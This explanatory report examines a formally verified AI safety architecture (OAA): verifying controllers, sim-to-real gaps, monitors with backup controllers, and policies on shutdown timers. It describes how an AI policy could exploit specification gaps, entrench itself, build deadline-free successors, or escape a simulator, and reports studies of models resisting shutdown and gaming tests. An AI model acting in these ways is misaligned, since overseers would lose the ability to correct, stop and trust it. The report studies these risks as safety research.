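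Because of rounding, the same input could violate a requirement on one computer and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists. So even the field's main competition doesn't yet enforce the separation between search and checking that OAA depends on.

A separate contest covers networks that control something over time, as OAA's policies would. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, the same ones as the year before. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The car ahead starts to brake, and the task is to prove that the two cars stay a safe distance apart for the next five seconds. In another, a network with 500 neurons steers a small vehicle for up to ten seconds. If distances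 are in metres, the vehicle's starting region is only 5 centimetres wide in each direction.

These periods are short partly because errors in the bounds can build up. The car's controller acts ten times a second, so if each step made the range of possible positions 5% wider than it should be, the range would be more than 11 times too wide after 50 steps, or five seconds. A certificate like the grid's avoids this because a proof about a single step covers all time, but someone has to find the right function. Sasaki and colleagues say the field's methods still can't handle the very large networks used in many real applications.

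In the 2024 plan, developers would turn a frontier model into a network that is easier to verify, for instance by removing parts of it or training a smaller network to imitate it. Dalrymple never proposed verifying a frontier model as it stands. Nobody knows how much of the model's ability the new network would keep. On the evidence so far, the hypothesis is plausible for small controllers but unproven for anything capable enough to do what OAA was designed for.

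### Why better theorem provers only partly help

By late 2026, AI systems were writing long computer-checked proofs of research mathematics, including solutions to famous open problems. A year earlier, a November 2025 paper in *Nature*, which Ammann includes in her reading list for ARIA's programme, was still about Olympiad-level problems. People didn't have to trust the AI systems or follow their reasoning to know that the formal statements were true. This is the best evidence yet that a powerful, untrusted prover and a small, trusted checker can work together.

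In May 2026, Ammann wrote that people's ability to verify programs hadn't kept pace with AI's ability to write them. She mentioned a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI model completed fewer than half of TLAPS-Bench's proofs about software models.

It is even harder to prove that a learned controller meets its specification. Mathematicians usually conjecture something because they have noticed some structure, and programmers usually have a reason for each line of code. Training adjusts a network's parameters until the results are good, and there may be no short explanation of why the network always behaves well. Ammann says that an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She therefore prefers learned certificates, which let AI do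 the searching while the checker stays small.

One advantage controllers have over conjectures is that developers can change them. If nobody can prove that a policy is safe, developers can train another that is slightly less efficient but easier to analyse. They can also have an AI write part of the controller as an ordinary program, because theorem provers work better on ordinary programs.

Dalrymple's thesis includes a particularly promising design of this kind. A large network proposes actions, a fast verifier checks each one before it happens, and a simpler backup policy takes over if the check fails. On the grid, the network could use any strategy for buying and storing electricity, but the verifier would block any action that left too little in the battery to survive a fault. The engineers would then only have to prove that the verifier and the backup keep the grid safe, without analysing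 the network. This would work well where staying within a few limits is enough to prevent harm. It would be much harder for a task such as designing a new machine, where the verifier would have to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar design in a fraction of a second.

### Nate Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, doubts that dividing the work between components removes the danger. In response to Drexler's open agency model, he argued that either no part of a system made of separate services has the kind of intelligence that matters, so the system can't do what people need, or one part does, and that part poses the whole alignment problem.

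Soares applied this to Dalrymple's plan in a comment beneath the 2022 post. He imagines asking for a policy that places two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and has no other large-scale effect. People build the world model, and something "untrusted and quite capable" searches for a policy and a proof that it meets this description. The policy would probably be a very capable general intelligence. Soares objects that finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning a general AI, and that anything able to find it puts adversarial pressure on the theorem.

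A search for the highest-scoring policy can select one that exploits a gap in the specification, even without any malice. Suppose a million policies have valid proofs, and one of them exploits such a gap to score 150, while the rest score at most 100. A random choice would almost certainly avoid that policy, but an optimiser will choose it if the search finds it. A more powerful search can therefore produce a more dangerous result, even if every proof is correct.

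Dalrymple accepts that one part of OAA, the planning stage, would contain most of the intelligence. He says that formal specifications and model checking direct it at the right objective. He also argues that model checking would completely rule out behaviour that violates the specification, even in unfamiliar situations. A trained system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards for various reasons, such as having learned the wrong goal or deceiving its developers. A proof that covers every situation in the model excludes the bad behaviour, whatever its cause.

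The proof is a strong safeguard against a policy with hidden motives that behaves well only when someone is watching, because it also covers the times when nobody is. But the optimiser can still exploit gaps in the specification and the world model.

The rule that AI guidance can't affect correctness protects fully against an AI that suggests where to split a range of sensor readings, but only partly against one that designs policies. Many policies may satisfy the same theorem, and the AI influences which of them people see. If it had aims of its own, it could propose only policies that served them. The bargaining solver and the stakeholders' review might catch some of these policies, but only if the harm showed up in the model or the reports.

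A certificate for the finished policy also doesn't make the search for that policy safe. A policy may become very capable during training, before anyone has proved anything about it. Until there is a proof, safety depends on computer security to keep the policy from exploiting a bug and getting out of the simulator.

Soares nevertheless thinks a theorem like this would be worth having, even if it couldn't quite withstand a superintelligent adversary. For a grid controller trained by a modest learning algorithm, the pressure on the theorem may be mild enough for careful reviewers to find the important gaps. The pressure would be greatest in the case OAA was written for, where people need the AI because it can find plans they would never have thought of.

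## From the formal simulation to the real world

Suppose the grid policy has a valid certificate and takes control of a real grid. The certified bound holds in reality as long as the model's credal set *T*(*s*, *a*) contains the true distribution *Q*(*s*, *a*) of what happens next, that is,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ∈ *T*(*s*, *a*)

for every state and action that comes up. If this condition fails even once, there is no longer any guarantee, although the policy may still work.

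Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for occasional errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model. Then the policy should meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

A policy that acts once a minute takes 10,080 steps in a week. If *ε* is one in a million, the formula gives 99%, but if *ε* is 1 in 10,000, it gives only 36%. The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a violation of the specification. Many errors would be harmless, but the operators would need some way to know which ones.

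### What a wrong range costs

In the grid example, the shortfall rises by one with probability *p* at each step and otherwise falls by one. The experts agreed that *p* is at most 1/3, and the certificate then limited the chance of ever reaching a shortfall of 10 to 1 in 1,024. For any constant *p* below 1/2, the exact chance is

(*p*/(1 − *p*))¹⁰,

because the shortfall has to climb ten units, and the chance that it ever climbs one more unit is *p*/(1 − *p*). If the true *p* is 0.4, the chance is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. That is some 18 times the certified bound, and the proof checker would find nothing wrong.

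The experts could have chosen a wider range to be safe, but that has a price:

| Highest *p* in the range | Best bound on ever reaching a shortfall of 10 | Starting surplus needed for a bound of 1 in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 8 |
| 0.45 | 13% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 100% | No surplus is enough |

At *p* = 0.5, rises and falls are equally likely, and the shortfall is certain to reach 10 eventually, however large the initial surplus. A range for *p* that includes 0.5 therefore gives no useful bound over unlimited time. It still gives a useful bound over 30 steps, where the chance of reaching 10 is at most about 7%.

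Short departures from the agreed range do less damage. The certificate's function *V* grows by 10% in expectation at each step when *p* is 0.4. If *p* rises that high for at most five steps, the bound grows by a factor of 1.1⁵, from 0.10% to 0.16%. But this calculation requires knowing how far *p* might move outside the range and for how long, and the model has to include that information too.

### Where the gap comes from

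A wrong value of *p* is a parameter error. The cracked lid on the water tank is a mechanism missing from the model, which is worse because nobody knows there is a parameter whose range should be widened. Other errors come from the equipment that connects the policy to the world. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lists noisy sensors, delays, and motors that don't respond to very small commands.

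Errors that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The tank holds 100 litres. When the level is below 90, its controller opens the valve, which lets in up to 5 litres a minute. If the sensor reads up to 1 litre too low, the level still stays below 96. If the sensor is accurate but its readings are a minute old, the valve may stay open for an extra minute, and the level stays below 100. With both faults, the level can get close to 101 litres, so the tank can overflow.

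The software can also differ from the function that engineers verified. Rounding is one cause, as the neural-network verification competition found. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis therefore includes a stretch goal of compiling a network into a program that very probably computes exactly the verified function. Even that program would run on a physical chip, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

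### Measuring the gap

The simplest remedy is to randomise the simulation. Engineers might draw *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 and the sensor delay from zero to three minutes, then train and test the policy on many combinations. This usually makes a policy more robust, but it proves nothing about untested combinations, and it can't vary a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such tests at level 3 on a scale of verification methods from 0 to 10, where strong guarantees start at level 8.

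Another method is to measure how wrong the model is and add that much uncertainty to it. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this with real robots, including small ones in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and one with four legs. The model treated each robot as a unicycle, with only a position and a heading. For each measurement, the researchers sent a robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and recorded how far it ended up from where the model predicted.

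They used the largest error they had seen as the bound. If the measurements are independent and come from the same distribution as later ones, the largest of *N* errors covers at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of future cases, with confidence

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴺ.

In the Robotarium, 600 measurements gave an error bound of 0.198, which covers at least 99.5% of cases with 95% confidence. A larger set of 2,400 was consistent with this bound. The researchers then added random errors of up to this size to the simulation and tried different controllers until they had one for each type of robot that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence.

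These controllers ran on the real robots without further tuning. The Robotarium task was to reach a goal while avoiding ten fixed obstacles and three moving ones, and the robots succeeded in all 40 runs. The four-legged robot had to avoid five fixed obstacles and succeeded in all ten runs.

This is good evidence that the method works on simple robots, but it doesn't establish a very low failure rate. With 40 successes out of 40, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 7%. For the four-legged robot, which had ten runs, that limit is 26%. The bound on the model's error also applies only to a single step. Over 200 steps, the number the researchers allowed for each simulated run, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula gives a probability of 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, that the bound holds throughout. Akella and colleagues also drew the simulated errors at random, whereas OAA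 would require the controller to work under the worst ones.

A gap measured in one environment may not hold in another, either. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that such measurements on a walking robot could be used to distinguish between environments. An operator who measured the gap on a laboratory floor would have to measure it again on gravel.

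Sangeerth and colleagues allow for more of the randomness in how a robot moves, but they tested only in simulators. They had earlier designed a controller for a small wheeled robot by measuring the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. That design assumed the simulator always responds to a command in the same way, although the simulator includes random noise. With that controller, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

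For the new version, they repeated each command 1,000 times from each of many starting states. They bounded the difference between the average result and the model's prediction, with an allowance for states they hadn't sampled. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

Sangeerth and colleagues' theorem guarantees, with about 96% confidence, only that the robot's average path avoids the obstacles, which can be true even if some individual runs crash. The bound is also loose. It allows an error of about 0.11 units of position per step, although the robot can travel only 0.01 units in that time. They leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

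ARIA's original plan also put simulation first. In his thesis, Dalrymple asked the machine-learning teams to demonstrate a certified controller only in simulation, and left real-world use to the applications teams. The verified software on DARPA's helicopter ran on real hardware, but the attackers tested the software's security, not the accuracy of a model of flight.

Once a system is running, its operators can use real data to correct the model, and Dalrymple wanted modeller AIs to help. Suppose the grid's shortfall rises in 400 of the first 1,000 steps. If *p* is constant, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.43, so the agreed range was wrong and the certificate no longer applies. A new certificate for values up to 0.43 would give a bound of about 6% for a grid that starts in balance. But *p* may not be constant, and 1,000 steps of mild weather contain very little information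 about storms.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Since nobody can be sure the model is right, Dalrymple's thesis adds checks that run while the policy is in control. A *run-time monitor* compares incoming observations with the assumptions of the safety proof. On the grid, it would count how often the shortfall rises.

Counting rises alone can be a slow way to tell two values of *p* apart. In 100 steps, a grid with *p* = 1/3 has about 33 rises and one with *p* = 0.4 has about 40, but the first grid will also have 40 or more about one time in ten. The difference becomes clear only over a longer run, such as 1,000 steps. The monitor should therefore also track how close the grid is to danger and hand control to a *backup controller* in time.

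Suppose the backup takes over for good when the shortfall reaches 5 and pays factories to switch off, which keeps *p* at or below 0.2 from then on. If the true *p* was 0.4 until then, the chance of ever reaching 5 is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. The chance of then going from 5 to 10 is at most (0.2/0.8)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The chance of ever reaching 10 is therefore at most about 1 in 7,800, well below the certified bound even though the original model was wrong. If the model was right, the chance that the factories ever have to switch off is at most 1 in 32.

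This arrangement is an example of the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first developed to test new controllers safely on critical systems. It combines a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one, and a monitor switches between them. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a version in the Boeing 777. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

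Verifying even a simple backup can be hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking a specific plan before each action:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller produces a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. For a car, the plan might be to pull over and stop.
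3. A decision module uses the model to check that the whole plan is safe.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
5. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan it stored.

If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, because the module replaces a stored plan only with another that it has checked. A mistake by either controller therefore can't make the system unsafe in the model. The fast verifier and backup policy in Dalrymple's thesis are based on this design. In the 2026 version, Ammann describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together as one system.

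Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one test, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots reached their targets. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed distance was 1.7. In a separate test with seven robots, allowing for sensor errors or random disturbances added only about 2 milliseconds to each check.

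They also simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, using neural networks designed to prevent collisions between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

That last result shows how much the method depends on the model. The simulated aircraft moved exactly as the decision module predicted, so a margin of six inches was enough. Real aircraft would need a wider one. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an accurate model, as traditional control theory does. But if the decision module uses the same model as the original proof, it will approve an action that is dangerous for a reason the model leaves out. A separate monitor must still compare the model with observations, and it must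 have time to act.

The backup also needs to work when the main model's assumptions fail. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup a smaller set of safety rules and a model that assumes less about the surroundings. The backup can't always switch the system off, since a car on a motorway still needs steering. On the grid, a storm that pushed *p* up to 0.4 might also stop some factories from responding. If the backup could then only keep *p* below 1/3, the chance of reaching a shortfall of 10 would be about 0.4%, four times the certified bound. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate systems are vulnerable to shared faults of this kind, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors.

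Engineers have to design these safeguards' rule for switching controllers separately for every system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The safeguards are still more practical currently than proving everything in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends them partly because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is not yet feasible.

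### A policy for a whole society

Akella and colleagues could measure their robots' errors hundreds of times because mistakes did almost no harm. A government can't try an AI's economic policy 600 times from random starting points, and watching for surprises once the policy was running would take far too long. Suppose the policy runs for a year and every day goes as the model allows. Even if the days were independent, the true rate of surprises could be as high as 0.8% a day at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one surprise in the following year would be 95%.

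Other kinds of engineering have become safe partly by learning from failures. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is an encouraging example of what good models can do, but engineers had many collapsed bridges to learn from, and the catastrophes that OAA is meant to prevent might happen only once.

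People also change their behaviour in response to a policy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record a poor guide. They suggest representing each person by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the policy is safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but if the set includes panic buying, strikes and sabotage, there may be no provably safe policy, as can happen when the grid's range includes *p* = 0.5.

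Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They first argue that a model can include uncertainty about itself, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. But as the grid's range shows, the guarantee can then become too weak to be useful. They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if it can do that, accurate models must be possible. This doesn't help OAA much, because OAA needs a model that people can audit, and the AI's model might be impossible for humans to understand. Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but the assumptions could still be false.

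A backup is also harder to provide. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but a society has no safe state to wait in while people fix the model. If an AI runs the economy, the officials who ran it before may have forgotten how. And no backup can undo certain actions, such as releasing an engineered organism.

The results for robots extend to some parts of a larger policy. Where the policy controls batteries, valves or vehicles, engineers can measure those machines' errors and give each machine a monitor and a backup. A government could also try the policy in one town first, but the trial can miss problems that appear only when every town uses it. For example, a policy that handles cold weather by buying electricity from neighbouring towns could work for years in the first town, then fail on the first cold night after every town has adopted it, because none would have electricity to sell.

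## Policies that expire and are derived again

A mistake in the world model does less harm if people have regular chances to correct it. OAA therefore gives every policy a fixed term, after which the policy stops and people derive a new one. This relies on the *time-bounded optimisation thesis*, the last of the four hypotheses in Dalrymple's 2022 post. The thesis is that a policy can perform well without *lock-in*, which means fixing the world's course beyond the policy's term. Dalrymple is "pretty confident" of it.

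### A timer instead of a button

An AI that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The same holds for most other goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a theorem that, under most reward functions, agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future will tend to avoid shutdown. An agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it gives up every other state it might have reached.

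Dalrymple's answer, from December 2022, was that an AI can still fetch today's coffee if it will be dead tomorrow. Its reward just has to end today. Suppose a policy acts for *τ* steps and earns between *a* and *b* at each one. Its choices can then change its total reward by at most

*W* = *τ*(*b* − *a*).

A policy that is still running after the deadline loses *CW*, where *C* is a number above 1 that the developers choose. If some policy can be certain of shutting down in time, the best possible policy does so with probability at least 1 − 1/*C*. A policy that missed the deadline with probability above 1/*C* would have an expected penalty greater than *W*, so a policy that always shut down on time would score higher even if it earned the lowest possible reward.

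For a grid policy that acts once a minute for a week and scores between 0 and 1 each time, *W* is 10,080. With *C* = 1,000, the penalty is about 10 million, and the best policy misses the deadline at most once in 1,000 terms.

The learning algorithm has to take account of the time as well as the state of the grid. It can work backwards from the deadline, using

*Qₜ*(*s*, *a*) = *Rₜ*(*s*, *a*) + E[max *Qₜ*₊₁(*s*′, *a*′)],

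where *Qₜ*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, *Rₜ* is the immediate reward, and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. After the penalty step, *Q* is zero everywhere, so nothing that happens later can affect the policy's choices.

This gives people a shutdown timer but not a shutdown button. A button is harder to design because the agent can influence whether anyone presses it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents whose preferences meet six assumptions. Such an agent will prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. Thorstad notes that some natural ways around this result reject the assumption that the agent doesn't care in itself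 whether it has tampered with the button. A timer avoids the problem because time passes whatever the agent does. The agent also has no reason to corrupt its own clock, since that would lead it to incur the penalty.

A timer doesn't help people who discover a mistake before the deadline, because the policy still has a reason to resist being shut down early. Dalrymple's example is a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry. If it could secure itself against shutdown in two minutes, it would lose a fifth of its folding time, which is worth doing if it would otherwise face more than a 20% chance of an early shutdown.

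### When entrenchment pays

Suppose a policy acts once a week and can entrench itself, for example by storing the grid's records in a form that only it can read. This costs 1 unit of reward now and returns 0.1 at each later step. With *n* later steps, the net gain is

0.1*n* − 1,

so entrenchment pays only if more than ten steps remain. A policy with five weeks left would lose half a unit. A twenty-year policy would get back about 104 units for the one it spent.

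Discounting future rewards, as reinforcement learning usually does, is a poor substitute for a deadline. If each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, the returns from entrenchment over an endless future are worth 0.1*γ*/(1 − *γ*). This exceeds the reward lost by entrenching whenever *γ* is above 10/11, or about 0.91. At *γ* = 0.99, the returns are worth 9.9, and they'll be worth the same next year, because the agent will still have an endless future ahead of it.

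A policy gains from entrenchment only if its term is long enough to make up for the initial loss. If entrenchment returned 0.1 a minute, a policy with a one-week term would make up that loss in ten minutes. Dalrymple assumes that taking over the world would take at least a day, so a laundry robot with a ten-minute term would gain nothing by starting. A more capable system might need less time, so people may have to shorten the term as AI improves.

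### Short jobs inside a longer one

OAA sets timers on both the top-level policy and the narrow policies it trains. For each narrow job, such as writing a program, moving a robot arm or talking to a patient, the top-level policy writes a specification and trains a separate policy. Kolly and Segerie explain that this training uses a detailed simulation of a small part of the world model. The top-level policy mostly doesn't need sensors, because the narrow policies report whether they have succeeded. When a narrow policy expires, the top-level policy decides whether to start another, but people decide whether to redeploy the top-level policy.

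Kolly and Segerie describe other limits that could supplement the timers. A narrow policy might be confined to one part of its surroundings, or several policies might have to agree before any of them acts, as with the triple-redundant systems in aircraft.

The two terms suggested for the top-level policy are a week and some number of decades. Dalrymple suggested decades to balance the harm from lock-in against the time people need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment, but in a comment from the same period he says roughly days. In the entrenchment example, an investment that loses money under the shorter term returns a hundred times its cost under the longer one. A timer measured in decades offers little protection from a very capable policy. Dalrymple acknowledges that a policy with enough time and ability to save the world would also have enough to take control of it.

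People could delete a policy before its term ends. Kolly and Segerie include this option but say it is useful for handling bugs rather than misalignment, since a misaligned policy might resist deletion.

### Renewing a policy

Suppose a grid policy's term is about to end, and many homes have installed batteries since it began. Renewal would go roughly as follows:

1. Operators collect the term's observations, including near misses and any events that the model had ruled out.
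2. Modeller AIs propose changes to the world model, such as adding the home batteries, and experts review them.
3. Stakeholders and elicitors rewrite the desiderata that depended on the changed parts. A rule about power reaching a house might now have to be about power reaching a ventilator inside it.
4. The stakeholders bargain again, from a new disagreement point, because the old policy has changed what each of them would have without a deal.
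5. The planner looks for a policy that suits the new model and desiderata, and the checker verifies its certificate.
6. The new policy takes control and the old one shuts down.

The proof is sometimes easy to renew. If new evidence only narrows the experts' range for a probability, the old credal set contains every distribution in the new one, so the old certificate is still valid. If the range widens, the certificate may no longer be valid.

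The new guarantee also depends on the condition of the grid at the handover. In the earlier grid example, the certificate bounds the chance of ever reaching a shortfall of 10 at 1 in 1,024 if the grid starts in balance. If the old policy leaves a shortfall of 3, the bound rises to 1 in 128. A policy whose reward ends at midnight on Sunday also has an incentive to run down the batteries by then. The specification should therefore require each policy to leave a minimum reserve for the next one.

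Information can also be lost at the handover. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that today's language-model agents already work in episodes, stopping after each one until the user starts the next. When such an agent compresses its records to make room, it can silently lose constraints as well as facts. OAA's version-controlled model should prevent much of this loss if the old policy's commitments are recorded in the model and not only in the policy's own memory.

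Frequent renewal takes a lot of human labor. On the earlier assumptions about auditing, if 1% of the model's 50,000 patches change every week, the changes take 3,000 hours a week to read, which requires a permanent staff of 156.

### Damage and lock-in after the deadline

A policy whose goals end when it expires can still cause serious harm afterwards. One commenter on Dalrymple's idea imagines an AI that builds a skyscraper that will collapse as soon as the job is over, in a way people can't detect beforehand. The AI could do this without any hostility toward the people inside, because its reward doesn't cover them.

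The safety specification can therefore cover a longer period than the reward. A policy might earn reward for a week but need a proof that its actions are very unlikely to kill anyone in the next fifty years. The proof requires a model that remains accurate for fifty years, which may be feasible for a building but not for an economy.

Other people's long-term plans can also influence the policy. Dalrymple warns that an AI trained to imitate humans may pick up their interest in the distant future. The researcher John Wentworth pointed out that someone with long-term aims could offer the laundry robot help today in exchange for resources later. The robot would accept, because it doesn't care what happens later.

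A policy may change the people who later decide whether to renew it. *A list of core AI safety problems* says that a timer lets stakeholders change course periodically, as long as the specification keeps most people "physically and mentally intact". A commenter there adds that a time limit makes a plan less likely to alter people's values as a side effect, but that some influence is inevitable and the influenced values will shape the next specification. For example, a policy that decides which news people see could expire on schedule after leading voters to want the same policy again.

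### Successors

Wentworth's trade could lead the laundry robot to build a second AI with no deadline. The second AI would acquire resources for years, and the first would promise those resources to others in exchange for help with the folding.

The penalty for missing the deadline can create another reason to build a successor. Suppose the off switch fails one time in a million. With *C* = 1,000, the expected penalty for the weekly grid policy is a thousandth of *W*, or about ten minutes' reward. With *C* = 1,000,000, it is a whole week's reward, and the policy could gain a lot by building a successor to make sure it really is off. Raising the penalty strengthens the policy's incentive to shut down, but it also makes such a successor more valuable. Dalrymple thinks that with a moderate penalty, building one wouldn't be worthwhile. A critic replied that a policy which has finished its task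 with half a day left has no better use for the time.

Thornley's alternative to a timer has a similar gap. In *The shutdown problem*, the agent has no preference between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time, so it has no reason to give anything up to run longer. But a commenter describes an agent that secretly builds a successor without a shutdown button. Building the successor openly might take fewer resources, but people could then interfere, so the agent's preferences don't rule out secrecy.

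OAA's specification can address this by forbidding a policy to leave any program running after its term. *A list of core AI safety problems* also proposes limiting the complexity of the plans that people take out of the planning system, so that they are too simple to hide another superintelligence. The rule about programs is awkward to apply because the top-level policy's normal job includes creating other policies. Each of those would need a deadline no later than its parent's, as would anything it created in turn. The checker could verify this only for computers in the world model.

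### Renewal under pressure

A policy can expire before its replacement is ready. On a power grid, stopping the old policy could cause a blackout, and a backup controller may be able to run the grid for only a few days. The operators could restart the old policy with a new time limit, but nobody would have checked whether the old model still applies. The easier it is to restart the policy, the less reason anyone has to finish the review.

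Operators could prepare for delays by getting a proof that covers more than one term. The grid certificate has no time limit, so to restart that policy safely, they would only need evidence that the agreed range is still right and that the grid has enough in reserve.

Experience with AI agents suggests that people will grant approvals carelessly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking for approval too often leads to fatigue and to broad permissions that the system remembers, while asking too rarely lets permission outlast the reason for it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), which examines eight coding agents, calls such lingering permission "residual authority". It is a particular concern for scheduled agents, which run when no user is present to approve anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on long-running agents, of which only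 72 deal with authority. They contain ways to grant and check permission, but almost none to revoke it while an agent is running or to let it expire.

These works concern permission to use files and tools, not formally verified policies. But the temptation would probably be stronger in OAA, where each renewal takes thousands of hours of reading and most reviews would find nothing wrong. Longer terms would reduce the burden but increase the reward for entrenchment. A sensible compromise may be to renew routinely when the evidence stays within the model's limits, and to require a full review when it doesn't or after a fixed number of renewals.

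### Whether trained systems respect a deadline

Dalrymple's result is about the best possible policy, but training may produce a different one. He acknowledges that a trained system might pursue its own goals and ignore the deadline in unfamiliar situations. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for concern, which is that training doesn't settle how an agent values states it has never encountered. If one set of values makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the values of shutdown and a state the agent can keep revisiting gives another set under which the agent stays on.

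Rewarding shutdown directly can go wrong in two ways. An agent might learn to value the steps that lead to shutdown, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, and then stay on to keep taking them. Or it might shut down as soon as it can, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls "suicidal" behaviour. OAA's specification can guard against both failures by requiring a proof that the finished policy does its job and shuts down on time, whatever it learned to value.

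The best experimental support for limiting an agent's horizon comes from *MONA*, in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained agents to consider only the immediate reward for each action. An overseer also rewarded actions that looked useful for the future, without waiting to see their results. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote much better programs. In a simulated grid, the ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

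This shows that a shorter training horizon can remove the incentive for a harmful plan. But the language-model tests had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't guarantee how the trained agent will behave. The method also loses good strategies that the overseer can't understand, which are the ones most valuable to OAA. A policy trained to plan for a whole week could still find those strategies, but it could also find harmful plans that are rewarded within the week.

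Language models also vary in how well they reason about deadlines. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With a deadline one to five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. A small Qwen model chose the larger sum about half the time, while several leading models chose the smaller one 95–100% of the time. The models they tested for patience discounted future rewards three to eight times less steeply than people do, so developers can't assume that a model will be short-sighted by default.

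Developers may be able to adjust how strongly a model prefers short-term or long-term outcomes. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a direction in a larger Qwen model's internal activity that corresponds to this preference. Pushing the activity along this direction made the model markedly more or less patient in choices about money. The experiment didn't test whether the model would plan beyond its own shutdown.

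Tests of shutdown itself have given mixed results. Thorstad describes an experiment in which 13 models solved maths problems and were told partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The setup resembles a timer because the models were warned in advance. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour.

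*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of 150 coding tasks and sessions and collected 63,000 responses from seven recent models. When the models could check whether a request was genuine, they failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during software repairs, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. For scheduled shutdowns during command-line tasks, the figure was 6.4%. Without a way to check, the models ignored far more requests. When the request gave a nearly exhausted token budget as the reason, they failed to comply 21% of the time during software repairs and 31% during command-line tasks. Kimi K3 treated one such request as a reason to finish quickly.

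In the entrenchment example, an agent has less reason to resist as the end approaches. During software repairs, though, non-compliance with shutdown requests rose from 0.3% early in the recording to 1.2% near the end, partly because models said they were almost finished. These models seem to resist more to complete the task than to survive, which is less sinister but could still make a policy overrun its term. The requests also came without warning, so the results are better evidence about shutdown buttons than about timers set in advance.

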